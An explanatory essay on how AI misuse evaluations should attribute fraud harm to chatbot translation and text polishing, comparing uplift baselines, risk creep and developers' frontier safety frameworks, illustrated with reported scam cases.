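# How much harm to credit to AI translation and text polishing in misuse evaluations

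## Uplift, baselines and everyday language tools

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a gang of scammers, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as lawyers able to recover money people had lost to earlier frauds. The gang used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from its targets. Free online translators had done that job, though imperfectly, since the early 2000s.

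AI developers and outside testers run misuse evaluations to study how much a model would help someone who wants to do harm. The results inform which requests a model should refuse and how closely its developer should monitor users. Translation is hard to evaluate because a model that translates a fraudster's messages contributes to real harm, but the fraudster could have got a similar translation elsewhere. The same is true of polishing, which means correcting and restyling text the user has already written. In both cases, evaluators have to decide how much of the harm to credit to the model.

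### What uplift measures

The usual term for the model's share is uplift: the expected harm when an actor has the model, minus the expected harm when the same actor has the best alternative. In symbols,

uplift = E(harm | actor, model) − E(harm | actor, best alternative)

where E stands for the expected value, an average over the ways things might turn out. The alternative is the baseline. It might be no tools at all, the best tools of some earlier year, or the best of everything available today. Marginal risk is the same subtraction carried out for society as a whole: the risk that a model adds beyond a baseline, as opposed to the total risk of the activity. Fraud could cost its victims billions while the marginal risk of one more chatbot was close to nothing.

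To use the formula, an evaluator must first choose an actor, an alternative and an outcome. The choice of actor matters because a fraudster who is a native English speaker gains nothing from a translator when writing to Americans, whereas a Mandarin speaker with a little school English may gain a great deal. Weapons researchers make this choice carefully. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model helped people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and set limits on participants' prior knowledge. For biology, the minimum was one college-level course and the maximum was an unfinished degree. A study of fraud would need a similar rule for how well its participants write the target's language.

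The alternative to compare against is harder to settle. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use for AI models: human performance on the task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that for many risks it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether it should include the company's own. An evaluator can measure the outcome in replies, payments or dollars lost, and a tool that doubles the replies may not change the dollars lost.

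People also use the word "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several organisations' definitions and finds that they conflict. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, means a change in performance from one version of a model to the next. Two organisations can therefore both report "no uplift" after measuring different things.

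*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the advantage that a determined user gains from a model relative to open documents, search engines and "commodity software already available". This is the most useful definition for translation and polishing. Commodity capabilities are those that cheap and widely available tools already provide. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, concludes that a model that merely replicates such capabilities adds minimal risk. It also acknowledges that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the tools that people already have.

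Gupta and colleagues distinguish "generative" uplift, where the model helps to create a plan from scratch, from "revisionist" uplift, where it helps to improve an existing one. A fraudster who pastes in a finished message and asks for better English is seeking revisionist uplift. To measure this kind, the researchers had one group plan without the model on the first day and revise with it on the second, then compared the two sets of plans. Nobody in the study spent the second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day's work. An evaluation of polishing needs to account for the same effect. If a scammer spends ten minutes polishing a message with the model, the fair comparison is the message they would have sent after ten more minutes with a grammar checker.

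### Translators and grammar checkers before chatbots

When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, machine translation had already been free and popular for a long time, and it had improved in steps.

*Breaking down the language barrier* (2012) is Google's own account of the early history of its translation service. In 2001 Google offered translation between English and eight other languages, but it admits the quality was poor. It then switched to a statistical approach, in which the software learns from large amounts of text. The first version needed 40 hours and 1,000 machines to translate 1,000 sentences. A year later, the system could translate a sentence in under a second, and Google announced the new approach in April 2006. By 2012, the service covered 64 languages, had more than 200 million users a month, and could translate speech on a smartphone.

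The largest jump came in September 2016, when Google moved Chinese-to-English translation to a neural network that took in a whole sentence at once. The older software had translated words and phrases largely independently. Le and Schuster (2016), in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, reported that the new system cut errors by 55% to 85% or more on several major language pairs, as judged by bilingual raters. The test sentences came from Wikipedia and news sites, whose language is quite different from that of flirtation or a demand for payment. Le and Schuster also reported that the system still dropped words, mangled names and rare terms, and translated each sentence without regard to the paragraph around it.

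DeepL, a rival neural translator, appeared at the end of August 2017 with seven European languages. *DeepL Questions* (2017), in the American Translators Association's magazine, the ATA Chronicle, reported that its results often seemed better than Google's or Microsoft's. On 30 December 2021 the messaging app Telegram, which had over half a billion users, added a button that translated any message inside the app. This helped users read messages, but the announcement mentions no help with writing them, so a scammer would still have had to translate replies outside the app.

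Grammar checkers are older still, though for decades they were much weaker. Programs of the 1970s and 1980s mostly matched text against lists of trite or misused phrases. Microsoft Word has underlined bad grammar since the mid-1990s, as Quartz recalled in 2018, but the linguist Geoffrey Pullum was still complaining in 2007 that taking a grammar checker's advice would usually make one's prose worse. What changed matters was a borrowing from translation. Google began to treat faulty English as if it were a foreign language and to translate it into correct English. Sivaji (2019), in *Why so tense?*, announced the resulting suggestions for paying business customers of Google Docs and said that they could catch errors ranging from "a" versus "an" to badly built subordinate clauses. (Google's own research found that linguists disagreed about one suggestion in four, so "correct" has some give in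 it.)

The best-known specialist is Grammarly, founded in 2009. Grammarly (2022) reports that it released a free browser extension in 2015, added a tone detector in 2019, and grew from 1 million daily users to 30 million between 2015 and 2020. By 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it also offered to rewrite whole sentences and adjust tone.

A patient fraudster in 2021 could therefore translate a message in one window and tidy it in another. But none of these tools, as their makers described them, would follow an instruction to answer a worried victim in American English and in the style of a lawyer, the kind of request the Cambodian gang made to ChatGPT. We need evidence to know how much that difference helped in practice. Browsers, word processors and messaging apps now all have language help built in, so evaluators who compare against a group with "no tools" are using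 an artificial baseline.

### Ten thousand messages

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose a fraudster sends 10,000 scam messages in a language he writes badly. 50 people reply if he uses no tool, 90 if he uses an older translator, and 100 if he uses a chatbot. If he uses the chatbot and the translator together, 100 people still reply, because the translator adds nothing the chatbot doesn't already provide.

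| Baseline | Replies at the baseline | Replies with the chatbot | Chatbot's credit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 50 | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Older translator | 90 | 100 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Equally good rival chatbot | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |

Each of these credits is correct, but they cannot simply be added up. Measured against no tool, the translator gets credit for 40 replies and the chatbot for 50, a total of 90, although the two together added only 50. The total counts 40 replies twice because either tool would have brought them in. If the translator is counted first, it gets 40 and the chatbot gets 10. If the chatbot is counted first, it gets all 50 and the translator gets none. Adding also fails with two equally good chatbots, because each gets no credit when the other is the baseline, even though the fraudster would have had ten fewer replies without either of them.

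The last column follows Vaccaro and colleagues, who prefer to express uplift as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. Because a ratio has no units, it can be compared across very different tasks. It becomes infinite when the unaided person would have achieved nothing, which they treat as a warning that the model has made an incapable actor capable. Translation triggers this warning rather easily. A fraudster who knows no Indonesian gets no replies from Indonesians unaided, so any chatbot provides infinite uplift over a no-tool baseline, as does the 2012 version of Google Translate. The design used by Vaccaro and colleagues avoids this problem because the people who work without AI keep their search engines and other common tools, presumably including a translator.

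For mass fraud, the difference is a better measure than the ratio. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues for absolute figures because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. At the rates in the example, a gang that sends ten million messages gets 10,000 more replies with the chatbot than with the translator, even though the ratio is only 1.1. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, planning studies around a ratio of 5 as the smallest effect of safety concern. The chatbot would fall below that ratio even when compared with no tool at all.

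Williams and colleagues note that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, partly because catastrophes are rare and leave little data. That reason applies less to fraud, which is common and which victims report in large numbers. Total risk is therefore easier to measure for fraud than for biological weapons, although the records rarely show which tools the fraudster used.

### From replies to money

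Replies do nobody any harm by themselves. What a scam operation earns depends on a chain of stages, and a simple model multiplies them:

yield = people reached × share who reply × share of those who pay × average payment

To continue the invented example, suppose that 5% of the people who reply go on to pay $1,000 each. The expected yield is then $2,500 with no tool, $4,500 with the translator and $5,000 with the chatbot. As long as a change at one stage doesn't affect the rates at the others, the total rises by the same percentage as that stage, so the chatbot brings in 11% more money than the translator because it gets 11% more replies.

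Real operations often have a bottleneck, a step that limits the results so that improving the other steps changes little. Suppose the gang has only enough staff to carry on 40 conversations. Whether 50, 90 or 100 people reply, the gang talks to 40 of them, collects two payments and makes $2,000. The chatbot's credit is then zero against every baseline.

But the chatbot might also draft replies so quickly that the same staff can handle all 100 conversations. The gang would then make $5,000, while a gang with the translator would still make $2,000. The chatbot would be credited with $3,000 more than the translator, compared with $500 more when nothing limited the conversations. An evaluator who looked only at how well the first message read would miss nearly all of that $3,000.

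There is good evidence that payment processing was a bottleneck for spammers around 2010. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam email from the inbox to the sale. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010, crawled the sites behind them, and made more than 100 purchases to see who took the money. A handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software that the spam advertised. Spammers could find new web domains and servers fairly easily, but few banks were willing to process their card payments. Better English in the emails would not have changed that. A fraudster who asks for cryptocurrency needs no such bank, however, so payment may not be a bottleneck in other kinds of fraud. From the scams it has disrupted, OpenAI judges that the way a scam reaches its targets, whether by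 mass text message or targeted advertisement, plays a significant part in its success regardless of how much AI it uses, though it calls its own evidence fragmentary.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the same arithmetic to nine kinds of cyber attack. They estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does, first with negligible use of AI and then with it. This lets them distinguish between a higher chance of success per attack, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to reach victims who were previously out of range. For AI translation, reaching new victims may matter most, since a new language can open up a whole country. They estimated that AI contributes through all four factors, with none dominant. Their figures are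 of little use for assessing scam messages, because they rest largely on how experts, some simulated by language models, interpreted the results of hacking tests, and the study had no benchmark for the manipulation of people.

### Three views of the right comparison

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) asks what additional risk a model brings relative to existing technology. Those who follow it would count only what a chatbot adds to the tools people already have. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that a baseline that absorbs each new model (a post-AI baseline) can make every release look safe while the risks accumulate. Those who share this worry would fix the comparison at a past date such as 2023 (a pre-AI baseline) and track the total risk. A third group would measure what the whole operation costs and brings in, rather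 than study single messages.

How far apart these views are depends a good deal on the facts. If older translators worked nearly as well on scam messages as on news articles, or if victims hardly care about fluency (how much a text reads as if a competent native speaker wrote it), then little harm should be credited to the chatbot's better wording, whether the baseline moves or stays at 2023. The remaining argument would be about speed, staffing and cost.

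## The view that only what a model adds to existing tools should count

Suppose OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse any request that looked like part of a scam. The hypothetical fraudster with 10,000 messages would go back to his older translator, so the refusal would prevent only ten replies, not the 50 credited to the chatbot under a no-tool baseline.

People who would count only marginal risk argue that a refusal can prevent only the harm that depends on the model. If a free website would have produced much the same message, the victim gets much the same message whatever the developer does. On this view, credit is a forecast of what a restriction would change, and it is separate from blame. Someone who knowingly translates a ransom note does wrong even if another translator is readily available, but a developer can't use that fact to work out which safeguards would save anyone money.

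Giving the model too much credit also has drawbacks. Safety staff who spend their hours on a translation filter can't spend them on kinds of misuse for which no free substitute exists. The filter would also block honest users. If one translation request in 10,000 came from a fraudster, a filter that blocked 90% of fraudulent requests and only 1% of honest ones would still turn away about 110 honest requests for every fraudulent one. Reading each request more closely might not help much, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists translation among the requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

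The argument about honest users is weaker than it looks, though. They can use the free translator too, and if it is nearly as good as the chatbot, a refusal inconveniences them little. Refusals burden them most where the chatbot is clearly better, which is also where it gives fraudsters the most uplift. Still, honest users far outnumber fraudsters, so even a small nuisance to each of them adds up.

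### Six steps applied to a translated scam

The most developed version of this view is a six-step framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a position paper led by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. They adapted it from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack, how, and what obstacles they would face. They designed the framework for open-weight models, but its steps apply equally well to other models.

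A scam that OpenAI disrupted in 2025 is a good test case. A group probably based in Cambodia sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, inviting people to join WhatsApp groups with names similar to a real investment firm's. Anyone who joined saw half a dozen people chatting about their investments. The scammers had invented the entire conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block.

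An evaluator begins with threat identification, which means specifying who does what to whom and with what resources. "AI-enabled fraud" is too vague, because a lone fraudster and an organised scam centre need different things from a translator. Here the actor is a group that works in Chinese and can run several fake identities at once, and its task is to sound like many different American investors.

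The evaluator then needs an estimate of the existing risk, meaning the harm that such scams do without the model. Here, that would be how much Americans lost to similar investment scams before chatbots, and roughly how the gangs translated their messages then. Without this estimate, the evaluator can't tell whether the model increased the harm or was merely used in scams that would have done as much harm without it.

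The third thing to establish is what defences already exist. The paper's examples are spam filters and criminal laws. In the Cambodian case, the defence that worked was WhatsApp's ban on the fake investment groups, after which the scammers resorted to telling their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. Going by OpenAI's account, the quality of the scammers' English didn't prevent the ban.

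Only then does the evaluator look for evidence of marginal risk. A model might duplicate an existing risk, as when a chatbot repeats biological facts from Wikipedia, or it might add a risk that existing defences already handle. Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors put phishing in the second group, because filters in email services and operating systems detect phishing emails "whether human or AI-generated".

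The point about filters is plausible. When readers questioned it, the researchers replied that the malicious part of a phishing email is usually the link or the attachment, and better prose changes neither. But the paper supports the point with software companies' pages about their own filters and security settings, one from 2007, and cites no test in which filters caught human and AI-written emails equally often. A filter that also reads the text might do worse against messages that a model has reworded in many different ways. The point doesn't apply to a scam like the Cambodian one, where the target has already joined a WhatsApp group and the messages don't pass through an email filter.

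The fifth step is to ask how easily people could defend themselves against any harm the model adds, including with the help of AI. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. This is encouraging, but protective uses also have to be compared with what people could do without the model. Some of the people who showed ChatGPT a suspicious message would otherwise have searched for the phone number or asked a relative. Protecting them should count no more in the model's favour than a translation Google would have supplied counts against it. The estimate also counts uses rather than people affected, and a single use by a scam centre may reach thousands of people.

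Finally, the evaluator should state the uncertainties and assumptions. For the Cambodian scam, the main assumption is that the group would have carried on with an older translator. It might instead have stuck to Chinese-speaking victims or hired someone with better English, and each alternative implies a different uplift.

### Seven studies with missing steps

The paper uses the six steps to grade seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse commonly associated with open-weight models. It rates six as incomplete, all but a study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Two of the incomplete studies are relevant to this topic, Hazell's 2023 paper on using language models for spear phishing and Musser's 2023 paper on using them for disinformation.

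| Step | Hazell, spear phishing | Musser, disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Clear | Clear |
| Existing risk | Partial | Partial |
| Existing defences | Absent | Absent |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Absent | Absent |
| Ease of defence | Partial | Partial |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Absent | Clear |

Hazell described how unskilled attackers could have a model write personalised emails. The reviewers objected that the paper did not show whether such emails would get past email services' protections, and that Hazell had not considered whether writing them was already cheap without AI. Musser had evidence that models make propaganda cheaper to write. The reviewers asked whether anyone needed more of it, whether it worked, and what it cost to distribute. They thought that maintaining fake profiles and evading moderators probably costs more than the writing, but they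 gave no figures.

These marks are a little harsh. The reviewers picked studies that discussed openness, whether or not they compared open-weight models with anything, so some studies lost marks on a question outside their scope. The paper acknowledges that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, and claims only that the studies don't, on their own, demonstrate an increased marginal risk.

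*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* also lists several limits of its framework. The framework can't determine whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits or against the downsides of not releasing. It covers only risks that people have already thought of. It can show that groups such as developers and social media platforms need to act together, but it can't make them do so. Leaving out benefits matters a great deal for translation, since hardly anyone would propose restricting it if the benefits to honest users were weighed against the harm.

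### The view in company rules

Some of the largest AI developers have written a version of this view into their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains which risks belong in a frontier AI framework, a developer's plan for handling catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. For a risk to be included, the model has to be more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools", such as search engines. The Forum also looks for very large-scale harm, a credible path to that harm, and effects that could be immediate or irreversible.

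Translated scams probably fail the first and last of these tests. Fraud losses pile up victim by victim over months, which gives banks and police some time to respond. A company may therefore leave scams out of its framework without having concluded that its model adds nothing to them. The Forum points out that many developers handle less extreme risks through other policies.

Meta (2025) set a stricter standard. Its Frontier AI Framework placed a model at the critical level, at which development would stop, only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios that could lead to catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. A lower level covered models that gave "significant uplift" without enabling a whole scenario. Meta wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a model just because it had a particular capability. A chatbot could not uniquely enable a scam by translating it, because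 scammers could use Google Translate instead.

Meta has since mostly dropped that wording. In April 2026 it replaced the document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), presented as more rigorous. "Uniquely enable" remains only in one part of the critical level. Elsewhere Meta asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which a model can do even when other tools could contribute too.

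The baseline changed as well. Both versions cover only outcomes that are "net new", meaning that they could not currently be brought about at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost with existing tools. The 2026 version adds that these are tools and resources "without access to general-purpose AI". So when Meta decides which outcomes to cover, it now counts older translation tools as part of the baseline, but not rival chatbots. It also lists large financial losses from "scaled long form fraud" as a catastrophic outcome. In its scenario, AI makes scams much cheaper or faster by automating work such as choosing victims, messaging them, winning their trust and moving the money. Translation alone would hardly enable fraud on that scale, but anyone applying the test has to consider cost and speed as well as what was possible before.

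Microsoft has changed less. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) considers the uplift a model gives beyond "currently available tools and information", which include open-weight models. The February 2025 version also uses the phrase "significant capability uplift", and the 2026 change log mentions no change of baseline. Because open-weight models count as existing tools, each new one can reduce the uplift Microsoft measures, which is one route to what the Forum calls "risk creep". Microsoft rates the risk as medium if a model helps an unskilled attacker with low-level phishing by partly automating jobs such as finding targets, and it allows deployment under its ordinary rules. The 2026 version adds harmful manipulation to the capabilities Microsoft tracks, but without thresholds so far.

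Amazon looks for "material uplift" beyond publicly available research and tools such as internet search. It applies this test to weapons of mass destruction and hacking, and has a separate threshold for automating AI research. Amazon assessed Nova 2 Lite, a later model, in the same three areas, so fraud is still outside the framework.

None of these companies attaches a number to "material", "significant" or "substantially". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks and gave each one less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept, often because the thresholds used subjective words. (Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors.) Meta conceded in 2025 that evaluation science could not yet provide definitive figures for uplift. Two reviewers applying the same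 policy could disagree about whether a 10% rise in replies to scam messages is material.

### "No novel capabilities" in threat reports

OpenAI makes a similar comparison in its reports on banned users. Its October 2025 report includes three groups of hackers, and in each case OpenAI saw no sign that ChatGPT had given them capabilities they could not have found elsewhere. A Russian-speaking malware developer, for instance, got only what was available from "multiple publicly available resources".

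In the case closest to polishing, hackers using a cluster of Chinese-language accounts targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. They used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, typically short, formal notes from an invented academic or conference organiser. They often asked the model to adjust the tone or swap in regional terms, but they left in giveaways such as implausible contact details. OpenAI concluded that the model had introduced no new offensive capabilities and that the hackers had mainly sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows".

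It found a similar pattern among scammers. All the scam operations it had banned that year used AI primarily to save effort and work at a larger scale, typically by translating, writing messages and producing social media posts. Most fitted AI into scams they already knew how to run. One centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT for the routine task of allocating desks and dormitory places.

These findings are useful because they come from real offenders, whereas most uplift studies rely on volunteers. But while OpenAI can see what its users ask for and get back, it usually can't see how many victims replied or paid, or what those users would have done with another tool. It also has an interest in finding that its product made little difference.

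### From "nothing new" to "no more harm"

A model can add to harm even if it provides "no novel capabilities". According to OpenAI's own account, the advantage the Chinese-language hackers sought came from "linguistic fluency, localization, and persistence". If more fluent emails collect more passwords, the harm goes up even though the hackers can do nothing that they couldn't do before. Similarly, many more people cross the Atlantic now that flights are cheap, though cheap flights gave few people a new ability to cross it.

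*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* finds that open-weight image generators add considerable risk of fake sexual images, even though people had used Photoshop to make such images for many years. It gives two reasons: users can tune the models to depict a specific person, and the models make the job much easier for non-experts. It reaches the opposite conclusion about software that searches for security flaws, where attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. What a model adds therefore depends on how hard the job was with older tools as well as on whether those tools existed.

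Translation seems closer to the second case in one respect. Google Translate never required the skill and patience that Photoshop did, so a chatbot can't make translation much easier for beginners. Any large uplift would have to come from better translations or from getting through a whole conversation faster.

A second mistake is to treat missing evidence of marginal risk as evidence that the risk is low. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot gives fraudsters a worthwhile advantage over a translator. A study that never compares the two tools leaves that estimate at 50%, because it would find no advantage whether or not one exists. Now suppose a study does compare them, with an 80% chance of detecting a worthwhile advantage and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it finds no advantage, the probability falls to about 17%. By the reviewers' grading, the studies by Hazell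 and Musser did not make this comparison, so they leave the estimate unchanged.

Even a study that makes the comparison can easily be too small to detect a difference. In the invented example, 0.9% of recipients reply to the translator's messages and 1% to the chatbot's. A researcher would need to send about 150,000 messages with each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. An experiment with a few hundred volunteers would almost certainly find no significant difference.

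The researchers avoid both mistakes. When some readers took "marginal risk" to mean a small risk, the researchers replied that the phrase only describes a comparison and that the risk itself might not be low. They also said it was quite possible that AI-written spear phishing works better than human-written spear phishing, but that they were making no claim about it.

The framework leaves open how to act while the evidence is missing. The paper recommends that governments fund research first and consider further measures once the uncertainty has shrunk, if the marginal risk proves significant. This puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That seems reasonable for translation, given how many people rely on it and how easily a fraudster can get translations elsewhere. It seems much less reasonable where a single successful misuse could kill thousands, because the proof might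 come too late to help.

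## The view that the baseline should stay fixed and the total be counted

A developer who counts only marginal risk can get every decision right and still contribute to a large increase in harm. Jide Alaga and Michael Chen raise this worry in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline was pre-AI (fixed at a past date such as 2023) or post-AI (moving as new models come out).

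### Five small releases

A hypothetical series of releases shows why the difference matters. In 2023, a fraudster who sends 10,000 messages gets 90 replies using the best translator he can find. Five chatbots then come out, each slightly better than the last at writing to strangers. Each developer adds safeguards against fraud only if its new model raises replies by at least 10%.

| Tool | Replies | Rise over the previous tool | Rise over 2023 |
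|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 translator | 90 | – | – |
| First chatbot | 98 | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Second chatbot | 106 | 8.2% | 17.8% |
| Third chatbot | 115 | 8.5% | 27.8% |
| Fourth chatbot | 125 | 8.7% | 38.9% |
| Fifth chatbot | 135 | 8.0% | 50.0% |

If the developers compare each chatbot with the one before, none of them adds safeguards, and the fraudster ends up with 50% more replies than in 2023. With a fixed 2023 baseline, the second developer would have had to add them.

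The moving baseline still captures all of the harm. The five increases are 8, 8, 9, 10 and 10 replies, which add up to 45, the whole rise since 2023. But each developer checks only its own increase against the threshold, and nobody keeps a running total. The rule also favors small increases. If the first chatbot had never come out, the second would have raised replies by 18% and its developer would have needed safeguards.

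People who count only marginal risk can fairly reply that the fourth chatbot is still available when the fifth comes out, so if the fifth refuses to help, the fraudster loses ten replies, not 45. Ten is the right number for the fifth developer acting alone. But a regulator could have prevented all 45, and so could the five developers if they had agreed on a common rule. The right baseline therefore depends partly on who is deciding.

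Alaga and Chen would still let developers make comparisons, but want them to state which baseline they use, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last request is the hardest to meet because no single company controls the aggregate risk.

The example also leaves out that better translation can't do much more for a message once it reads as if a native speaker had written it. If a native speaker's version would get 105 replies, better translation could add at most 15 to the translator's 90, however many models came out. Any further growth would require something else, such as more persuasive arguments or faster answers. Small steps are therefore more worrying for chatbots in general than for translation alone.

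### Static and moving baselines

The Frontier Model Forum describes the same choice from the developers' side. It calls the problem in the table "risk creep", when many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a lot. It also warns that if the baseline moves, one irresponsible company can shift it for everyone by releasing a risky model.

The Forum sees problems with static baselines too. A company that keeps one could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and might not be able to maintain it without common standards across the industry. A static baseline also ignores changes in the world that have nothing to do with AI. This matters for fraud, where losses might rise because more people bank on their phones, or fall because banks get better at stopping suspicious transfers. An evaluator who compared this year's losses with those of 2023 would attribute both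 changes to the models. A fair comparison would be between the losses today's fraudsters cause with today's models and the losses they would cause now with the tools of 2023, but no record of losses contains the second figure.

Older industries mostly judge safety against a stable standard, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, whatever the record of other aircraft. European transport regulation has a relative rule, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so total risk stays level or falls, whereas a new chatbot adds to those already in use. The transport rule also becomes stricter as trains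 get safer, while a moving baseline for misuse becomes looser as chatbots get more capable.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* illustrates this loosening. It reserves the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones and recommends a standard evaluation for those that match them, so the same model could need the most intensive testing one year and only a standard evaluation the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparisons with other models as one input but objects to relying on them, particularly for open-weight releases. A company can withdraw a closed model quickly, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so every open-weight release stays in the baseline for good. If developers compare new models only with existing ones, the paper warns, the total risk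 could grow exponentially. For example, if each release increased replies by 9%, they would double in about eight releases.

### Competitors' models as the baseline

The most contested moving baseline is a competitor's model. In their October 2025 brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks. At least six of the frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. (Amazon's is a borderline case, since it mentions only "existing tools", which might include other models. Meta has since taken general-purpose AI out of its baseline.)

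OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Such clauses concern catastrophes, not everyday fraud, but it is tempting to apply the same reasoning to translation and argue that ChatGPT need not refuse to translate a scam message if Gemini will do it.

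According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to relax its safeguards on these grounds has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the relevant capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Even the first is difficult to establish for weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had definitively crossed a threshold.

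Comparing how well two models translate is easy, because anyone who knows both languages can give them the same message. Comparing their safeguards is harder, because an outsider sees only the translation. A chatbot may translate a scam message, for example, while its developer monitors the account and bans it a week later.

The third judgement depends on three conditions. For the total risk of misuse to stay level, criminals must already know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold, but their main example is a terrorist who wants a biological weapon. A fraudster who wants a translation has surely heard of Google Translate and can switch to it in seconds. He might still gain from using two tools, for example by translating routine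 messages with Google Translate and saving the chatbot for awkward questions. He could also divide a suspicious job between two chatbots so that neither company sees enough to ban him. On the whole, though, the argument for comparing with competitors is stronger for translation than for the weapons the clauses were written to cover.

Williams and colleagues warn that such clauses could erode safety standards even when the conditions hold. The least careful company could set the standard for the industry. Others might lower their safeguards suddenly to avoid a disadvantage, or gradually in steps too small to notice. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that companies might count models they expect their competitors to release, so each could behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

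Some critics would drop the concept of marginal risk. They argue that if a laboratory handled dangerous viruses carelessly, nobody would excuse it because another laboratory was just as careless. They also object that marginal risk treats other companies' behaviour as fixed, when the companies could agree to stop. And since there are only three to ten leading developers, each would account for at least a tenth of the total risk. If the total is intolerable, a tenth of it may be too.

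The best reply to the last point is that marginal risks aren't equal shares of the total when one developer is enough to cause the harm. Suppose each of three chatbots independently has a 70% chance of letting a gang work undisturbed. The gang's chance of finding at least one that does is 70% with one chatbot available, 91% with two and 97.3% with three. The third chatbot adds only about six percentage points, far less than a third of the total. If the chance were 1% for each chatbot, the third would add almost exactly a third. This reply is correct but not very comforting, because it means each developer has a better excuse as the total risk rises.

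The comparison with viruses doesn't suit translation well either. Almost everyone who uses a translator has harmless reasons, and no single translated message can do as much harm as a pandemic.

Anthropic's experience shows how awkward it is for one company to follow a fixed standard alone. Its earlier policies implied that it would pause development if it could not keep the risk from its own models acceptable. From October 2024, however, a broad escape clause let it lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic dropped the implied pause in February 2026, arguing that the total risk depends on what all developers do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund (2026) worry that this change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They still prefer it to keeping the pause and then invoking the escape clause. That would have given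 Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

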